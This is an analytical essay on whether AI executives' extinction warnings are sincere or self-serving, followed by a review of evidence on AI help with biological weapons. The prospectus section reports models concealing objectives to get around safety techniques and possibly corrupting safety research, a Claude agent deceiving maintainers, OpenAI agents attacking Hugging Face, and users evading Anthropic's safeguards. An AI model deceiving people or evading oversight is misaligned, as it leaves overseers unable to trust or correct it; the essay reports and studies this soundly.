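The charge of regulatory capture is that the warnings help the leading firms get rules that suit them. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, who said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". A company with this motive would probably support rules it already follows and oppose any that would burden it more than they burden its rivals.

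David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Serazio and Lennard can make their complaints without denying the danger, but Sacks and Trump say the alarm is false. If the alarm were a scare campaign, people outside the campaign should be much calmer than those inside it.

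Karpf also makes the gentler charge that Amodei is sincere but biased. In his view, Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry. Leaders like this would warn honestly but keep concluding that the right course is also one that keeps their company growing.

### Amodei's views before Anthropic

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, published the fullest reply to these charges on 15 October. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) says it is clearly false that the warnings are advertising, a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture. One of his reasons is that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

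His main example is a meeting on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. MIRI (2014) lists Amodei among the five participants as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI would not exist for another two years, or Anthropic for another seven. In MIRI's edited transcript, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, says he called the meeting because he, Amodei and a third guest had often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. Amodei was therefore discussing how to reduce the danger when he had no AI company to promote, and he came as a critic of MIRI.

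By July 2017 Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) describes him as concerned about AI risk and convinced that the most valuable safety research would also help with present problems. In a podcast interview that month, which Alexander quotes, Amodei said he hoped the growing number of organisations working on AI could learn to cooperate on safety, and feared they would otherwise race one another and neglect it. Alexander also cites a New Yorker report that Amodei that year hired a policy adviser who suggested a coalition of AI companies working with an international body. According to the adviser, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

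Amodei's call for companies and governments to slow down together resembles that suggestion, so he did not invent the idea to sell shares in 2026. This is good evidence that his concern is sincere and his warnings are not a hoax. He could still be biased, since he may have formed a belief at Stanford for good reasons and, thirteen years later, kept the parts of it that suit his business. The evidence also doesn't show that other executives are sincere. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says but does not extend the same trust to Sam Altman or Elon Musk.

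### People with less to gain

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology he had helped invent, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, began campaigning the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, says he is not worried. Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who are not worried can have a financial interest too.

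Some people who warn about AI have given up or risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this might cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that had not yet vested. Wanting to raise the share price does not explain why either man would be willing to lose his shares. But people sometimes sacrifice money for attention or for a cause, and the two men's sacrifices prove only that they believed what they said.

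Paul Christiano is a less clear example. Alexander counts him among those who left, because he quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. A month after Alexander's post, Christiano was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His warnings began well before that appointment, but he is no longer an outsider.

People who are not on a company's payroll may still not have formed their views independently. MIRI described Amodei, Karnofsky and the third guest in 2013 as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the people who worry most about AI have spent years in the same small circle, reading the same essays and sometimes working for the same organisations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Sacks's phrase has some basis here, but the circle formed before there was an industry to profit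 from it, and Hinton and Bengio reached their views after decades in academic computer science.

### The timing of the September warnings

The first evidence for the critics is the timing of the warnings. On 27 September the Associated Press suggested that the companies might gain from them in the coming midterm elections and share sales. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told its reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The companies had also used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

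The dates fit the claim that the warnings serve the companies. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. The public prospectus followed on 26 October, the midterms were held on 3 November, and trading began on 19 November. When the sale closed a day later, Anthropic said investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

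But a frontier developer is nearly always raising money. Anthropic had taken $65 billion from private investors in May, so a warning at almost any point in 2026 would have come shortly before or after a large deal. Amodei had already published a long essay on the dangers in January, and the heads of the major AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. His support for slowing down was new in September, and he gave other reasons for it, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

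A better test is whether the warnings became quieter after the sale and the election, as they should have if they existed to sell shares or influence votes. Instead, ten days after the sale closed, Anthropic delayed training a new model and Amodei published a second essay asking for binding laws. This is only weak evidence against the crudest version of the charge, because Lifland estimates that the delay may have hurt the company very little, and Amodei's wealth still depends on the share price. OpenAI's share sale is not due until 2027, so its warnings can't be tested this way until after that.

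### Does fear sell?

Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy. The market evidence is mixed. Lennard, who thinks the warnings are convenient for the companies, notes that AI stocks fell in the days when executives were issuing them. But in November Anthropic was able to charge $83 a share in its IPO, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and the shares opened about a third higher still, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

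The warnings did not frighten investors off. Investors may have taken them as a sign of power, as Serazio suggests, or ignored them and looked at the accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Growth like that would attract buyers even if the company had never mentioned extinction, so the share price can't show which explanation is right.

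Advertising is more informative because companies choose every word. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other advertisements offered help with a book club, a child's fan letter or a eulogy. Some company would presumably have used fear of extinction in a television commercial if it helped sell software.

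The public has not warmed to AI either. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". A frightened public is more likely to elect politicians who will restrict the industry, so the warnings could hurt the companies they are supposed to promote.

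Serazio's argument works better if companies are selling a reputation for handling danger rather than danger itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety. A bank has little reason to pay extra for a careful AI supplier unless it thinks a careless one could do damage. Anthropic therefore gains when customers believe that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the company to trust with it, and its warnings tend to contain both claims. The second claim deserves more suspicion, since a company gains nothing by persuading people that its own product is dangerous and out of control.

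### Present harms

Lennard's suspicion that the warnings are a distraction also starts with their timing. The executives issued them as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. If the executives hoped to draw attention away from these disputes, they failed. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Opposition might have been stronger without the talk of extinction, but there was little room for it to grow.

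Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also hard to reconcile with the charge. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a national security risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it significant harm with customers. A company trying to keep people from thinking about military AI would have avoided this public dispute. But the example covers only one company and one kind of harm, and it doesn't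 excuse Anthropic or anyone else from answering complaints about water, electricity or jobs.

Shoker's military example is a better criticism of the laws than of the executives' motives. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so several hundred civilian deaths in a lawful air strike guided by an AI targeting system would not count. People who worry about mass casualties from AI have no good reason to leave out the institutions that already kill people on that scale.

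But Shoker's argument is about priorities, and it doesn't show that warnings about pathogens or runaway agents are false. It depends on the assumption that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Sometimes it does, since newspapers have limited space on their front pages. In other cases the same work addresses both, as Amodei argued in 2017. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm to the company and also evidence about what more capable agents might do, and better security testing would have helped with both.

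### Do Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic?

Karpf concludes that everything Amodei asked for in September benefits Anthropic. The company had already committed to admitting outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would mainly burden its rivals. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, and a coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage. He adds that Anthropic can revise any of the proposals if they get in its way.

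Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports part of this. He concludes that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but will not slow down alone, because it thinks the rest of the plan is useful only if the whole industry takes part. The six-week delay in November was a small exception.

But a sincere company would behave in much the same way. If Anthropic believes that a practice makes AI safer, it should adopt it first and then ask the government to require it of everyone else. Proposals that suit Anthropic are therefore weak evidence of bad faith. To tell a sincere company from a self-serving one, you would have to look at how it responds to rules that would hurt it.

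In June Amodei asked for a regulator that could block or reverse a model's release, which would affect Anthropic more than most companies because it releases more frontier models. California's transparency law, which some of the industry resisted, places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic and spares the start-ups that a monopolist would want to drive out. But Karpf also mentions legal liability, which Amodei did not propose. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. If Anthropic campaigned for strict liability, under which it would have to pay for damage even when it had been careful, the charge of regulatory capture would be much harder to sustain.

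### Money on both sides

AI companies are spending more to influence the government, but they are not all asking for the same thing.

| Who spent or gave | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia on federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier | POGO |
| Meta on federal lobbying, same period | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Anthropic on federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $3.53 million, nearly triple the previous level | Digi.no |
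| OpenAI on federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $2.22 million, nearly double the previous level | Digi.no |
| AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms | More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | $79 million | Stan |

The lobbying figures come from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The donation estimate comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

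Meta, which has not made extinction a theme of its public statements, spent slightly more on lobbying in three months than Anthropic and OpenAI together had spent in the previous six. Companies can evidently get the attention of policymakers in Washington without warning of extinction.

Most of the election money went through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to Stan, it started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Earle reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to an affiliated group, Public First Action. Sledge describes that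 group as a nonprofit and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the company's money on elections. That condition restricts less than it appears to, because money for advocacy can free other donations for campaigning.

The networks' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who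 lost. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

This pattern counts against the view that the warnings are one industry-wide scheme. OpenAI's chief executive was asking for oversight while its president was one of the largest donors to a campaign against strict regulation, and Anthropic was funding the opposite campaign. The pattern is consistent with the narrower charge that Anthropic wants rules that suit Anthropic. It should also make people wary of those who dismiss the danger. Andreessen, who considers warnings of extinction unscientific, has put $25 million into keeping regulation light. Sacks, like Andreessen, is a technology investor.

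Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which weakens Trump's suggestion that the warnings help China. Someone sympathetic to the Chinese government would be very unlikely to ask for that. A unilateral American pause could help Chinese companies catch up, but that is an objection to one policy, which Amodei has explicitly rejected. The Trump administration also evaluates some of the companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, which suggests that officials are not sure the models are free of danger.

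### The prospectus of 26 October

Anthropic's prospectus looks at first like the best evidence that the company believes its own warnings, because lying to investors can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. In it, Anthropic writes that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse or weaponize them, or if they act with a lot of autonomy. Anthropic adds that people inside the company share this concern.

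Some passages are more specific. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around certain safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder to measure how well their goals match its own. Since the models write much of the company's code and increasingly do its safety research, a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also says that misuse in biology could do even more harm than past AI-assisted cyberattacks.

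The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI and sold shares in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. But length is a poor guide to fear of catastrophe, because the 93 pages also cover the Pentagon dispute, a shortage of computing power, dependence on a few large customers and the chance that important employees will leave.

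American securities law explains much of the rest. A company selling shares to the public has to describe the main risks to the investment. If it leaves out something important, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Listing too many risks is unlikely to get a company sued, so lawyers add every one they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of them.

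Anthropic had even less choice than most companies about disclosing the danger, because Amodei and Hubinger had both publicly estimated the chance of disaster. A prospectus that left out the danger would have greatly helped any lawyer representing angry shareholders. On 10 September, more than six weeks before anyone could read the prospectus's warning, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word it.

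The sentence about extinction in Anthropic's prospectus is almost no evidence that the company sincerely fears it, because lawyers would have advised a company that had invented the fear to impress investors to include the same sentence. The detailed admissions about concealment and declining measurement are somewhat stronger evidence, since a company could be sued for inventing facts about its own products.

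Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. This is Anthropic's claim rather than an insurer's judgement, and it concerns the size of a possible loss, not its probability. Insurers commonly refuse to cover war because wars are so expensive, so we can infer very little from their refusal about whether one will start this year. The prices that insurers charged AI companies, and the events they refused to cover, would be better evidence of how dangerous AI is, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the danger.

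Mowshowitz's complaint about the same document is nearly the opposite of Serazio's. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and vaguely, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company. If Anthropic were using danger as a sales pitch, this document would have been a natural place to stress it. The founders do write in their letter to investors that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", but that is much milder than warning investors that the product might kill them.

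His reading fits the charge of bias better. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's leases and other contracts oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing, $70 billion of it within a year. Executives with bills of that size have a strong incentive to believe that the danger is real enough that Anthropic is needed, but manageable enough that it can carry on. They could believe both honestly. This kind of bias is hard to test because there is no lie to uncover. The clearest sign of it would be a series of close decisions that all favored the company.

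### How much a speaker's interest matters

Even if all five charges were partly true, it would not follow that frontier AI is safe. The companies' interest in warning of a danger is a good reason to seek an independent assessment, but it has no effect on whether the danger is real.

Some invented numbers show how large the discount should be. Say you start with a 20% belief that a danger is serious. A disinterested expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, your belief should rise to about 69%:

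(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

An executive who profits from warnings might give one 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. The same words from the executive should raise your belief only to about 27%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

The executive's interest removes most of the testimony's value as evidence. But the testimony should lower your belief in the danger below 20% only if executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and none of the critics has offered evidence of that.

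How much to discount an executive's claim also depends on what the claim is. Amodei's warning that AI could be catastrophic may attract some customers, but it also invites regulation and public anger. The critics' evidence applies much more strongly to his claim that careful companies can make the risk very small, which his company needs to be true.

Readers who distrust all the companies can ignore the executives' probabilities, their promises and the prospectus, and still have evidence to examine. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw a Claude agent deceive software maintainers. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Both sources depend partly on the companies, since the institute needs access to their unreleased models and OpenAI knows most about what its agents were doing. Academics' controlled trials of how much AI helps novices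 in a laboratory depend less on the companies. If a model is free for anyone to download, outside researchers can repeat the experiments without needing the developer's permission or trusting its results.

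## Could AI help people kill on a large scale?

Biology dominates the argument about misuse because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading from person to person after the attack. If one small group could start an epidemic, AI that gave a few more people the necessary skills could matter a great deal. It would make little difference if mass killing always took thousands of skilled people.

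*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. About 70% thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They were more concerned about pandemics than about chemical attacks. These are opinions, but researchers can measure part of the risk through controlled trials of uplift.

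### A chain of stages

An attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row, and failing at any of them ends the attempt. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, not to estimate the real danger.

| Stage (invented figures) | Without AI | AI helps with planning | AI helps with laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a workable plan | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 2% | 2% | 20% |
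| Avoiding discovery | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Starting an outbreak that spreads | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Succeeding at all four | 0.1% | 0.18% | 1% |

Help with planning adds 40 percentage points at that stage but less than doubles the total. Laboratory help adds only 18 points, but it multiplies the total by ten because so few attackers got through that stage before. Defenders can also change the total by acting on a single stage. If better policing cut the chance of avoiding discovery from 50% to 5%, the total in the last column would fall back to 0.1%.

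The risk also depends on how many people try. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts a year would give about a 10% chance of at least one success that year.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled the risk from individuals and very small groups trying to start an epidemic. He put the probability of a successful attack at 0.15% a year. He then assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus and helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts would find satisfactory. This raised the probability to about 1% a year, which he equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

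In that scenario the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work rises elevenfold, from 1% to 11%, but the total risk rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%. People with doctorates in laboratory biology gain less, since many of them could already do the work. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with such AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without it. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates of the risk, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

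Forecasters expect the risk of disaster to rise more slowly than novices' laboratory skill. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The risk may have risen less than the success rate partly because the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices.

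### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on the laboratory stage comes from a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

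Their five tasks modelled the work of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The organisers chose a virus not known to cause disease. Staff taught safety but gave no technical help, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial mostly measured what the models could do rather than what they would refuse to do.

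Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, is 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

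Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, almost nine in ten novices would still have failed, and a true success rate near 40% is very hard to reconcile with four successes out of 77. By a standard calculation from the same counts, AI is unlikely to have added more than about seven percentage points. That is below the ten points in Righetti's scenario, although he had a harder task in mind. The ratio remains very uncertain, but the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists.

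There were also signs that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the AI group was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier one by coincidence). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned in advance. A modest benefit still seems more likely to me than none.

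Most forecasters had expected more participants to succeed. Parry and colleagues collected predictions before the results were known, and the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak and nine raised it.

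The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, and they did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and supplies and join the tasks into one project, all while avoiding attention. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, and more practice with AI than a four-hour training session provides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

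### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot may be unable to teach someone how to handle living cells, for example. If this is the main barrier, better models will help novices only slowly. But if the novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, the next generation of models could help them much more.

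In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to make some choices using only a computer, and a good model ought to help with those.

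Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group began their last attempt with choices that could have worked. In the original analysis, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which gives a success rate of up to 41% among the 29, compared with 21% among the 56. The original count therefore made hands-on work look like a bigger obstacle than the new count does.

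The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also give better answers to badly written questions, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. This is a good reason not to judge current AI by the trial's results.

The reanalysis is weaker evidence that hands-on skill doesn't matter. Of the 29 people whose choices could have worked, 17 still failed. Those who chose well may also have been more able, in which case correcting everyone else's choices would not have raised their success rate to 41%. The reanalysis suggests that a repeat with newer models would find more uplift, but nobody can tell from old transcripts how much more.

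In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, and they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

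The trial partly supports both sides of this dispute. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a much better result than the organisers had expected for a task thought to depend on tacit knowledge. The other core tasks were much harder than expected. Most of the graduates whom Jia and colleagues count learned in teaching laboratories, from people who could correct them on the spot, and no one has yet shown that AI can replace such teachers. But the argument shows that inexperience is a temporary barrier for anyone patient enough to practise.

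### Answers on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than on hands-on ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biological training eight sets of difficult problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, each worked on coding problems either with AI or with only the internet.

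Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Unlike the interval in the Active Site trial, this one is entirely above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

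A multiple can make a small gain look impressive, though. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives the underlying scores as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices using AI still got most of the answers wrong. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would lack.

The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not making full use of them. One likely reason is that a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one and sometimes overrules the good one. This also helps to explain the result in the laboratory, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment.

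The British government's AI Security Institute found something similar for written work. In its tests, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A feasible plan gets an attacker through one stage of the chain. In the invented example above, where half of attackers could already plan well, perfect planning would only double the total. If very few attackers can plan well now, help with planning matters much more.

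### What test scores leave out

Developers can't run an eight-week trial before every release, so they rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. By early 2025, one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But that score was a poor predictor of how much such models would help novices. A few months later, novices using models at least as good did no better than the internet group on the core sequence of laboratory work.

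Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed hundreds of papers on this problem in August 2026. Turner (2026) says *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* is mainly about what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A test can show that a model can correctly answer a hard question, but estimating risk also requires judging who would ask the question, whether they could use the answer, and what would happen at every later stage.

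Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks no longer give testers useful information, although models have recently improved most on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real danger. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reached a similar view of the developers' published tests, noting that even those designed around practical laboratory skills leave out many complications of real work.

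High test scores today are less informative than low scores used to be. If a model couldn't answer basic questions, its developer could say with some confidence that it wouldn't help a terrorist. Anthropic says it could give that assurance about its models from 2025 but can't give it about today's. This reflects uncertainty about today's models and doesn't show that they are dangerous.

### Five scientists and Claude

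Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's products in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes these are the first such case studies any company has published about its own products. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

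- A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more harmful. After Anthropic shut the accounts down, the operator was back within days, and began sending requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models.
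- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical.
- A customer of another reseller had a strong model, Opus 5, draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. It took about an hour. The safeguards didn't intervene, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
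- Two researchers used Claude in separate projects to catalogue or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The safeguards mostly let this through as well, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic writes that the cases are evidence of sensitive research by state-linked groups that routinely evade its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats". In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

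Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. All of it concerned diseases or pathogens that already threaten public health somewhere, and the American military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. Scientists might hide their location because they work for a secret programme, or because they want the best software and live in a country where Anthropic won't sell it.

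Some coverage went beyond the evidence. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes the people in these cases as "already trying to use AI to do harm", a claim Anthropic expressly declined to make.

The cases matter more because none of these people was a novice. Public argument and the best trials have concentrated on beginners, but a trained biologist starts much further along the chain and can recognise bad advice. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and very few want to kill, but each would need much less help. Anthropic's second case suggests that safeguards can limit the help such people get, but the first suggests that they may go elsewhere. The toxin cases show that a filter can't reliably distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner.

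### Why some experts trust the existing barriers

*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider current precautions sufficient; their case is stronger than critics sometimes admit.

The first barrier is motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* and Amodei both argue that the wish to commit mass murder and the expertise to do it with biological weapons rarely go together. Amodei fears that AI will supply the expertise, but that is so far a forecast. Terrorists have very rarely carried out biological attacks, even though textbooks, scientific papers and search engines have been available for decades.

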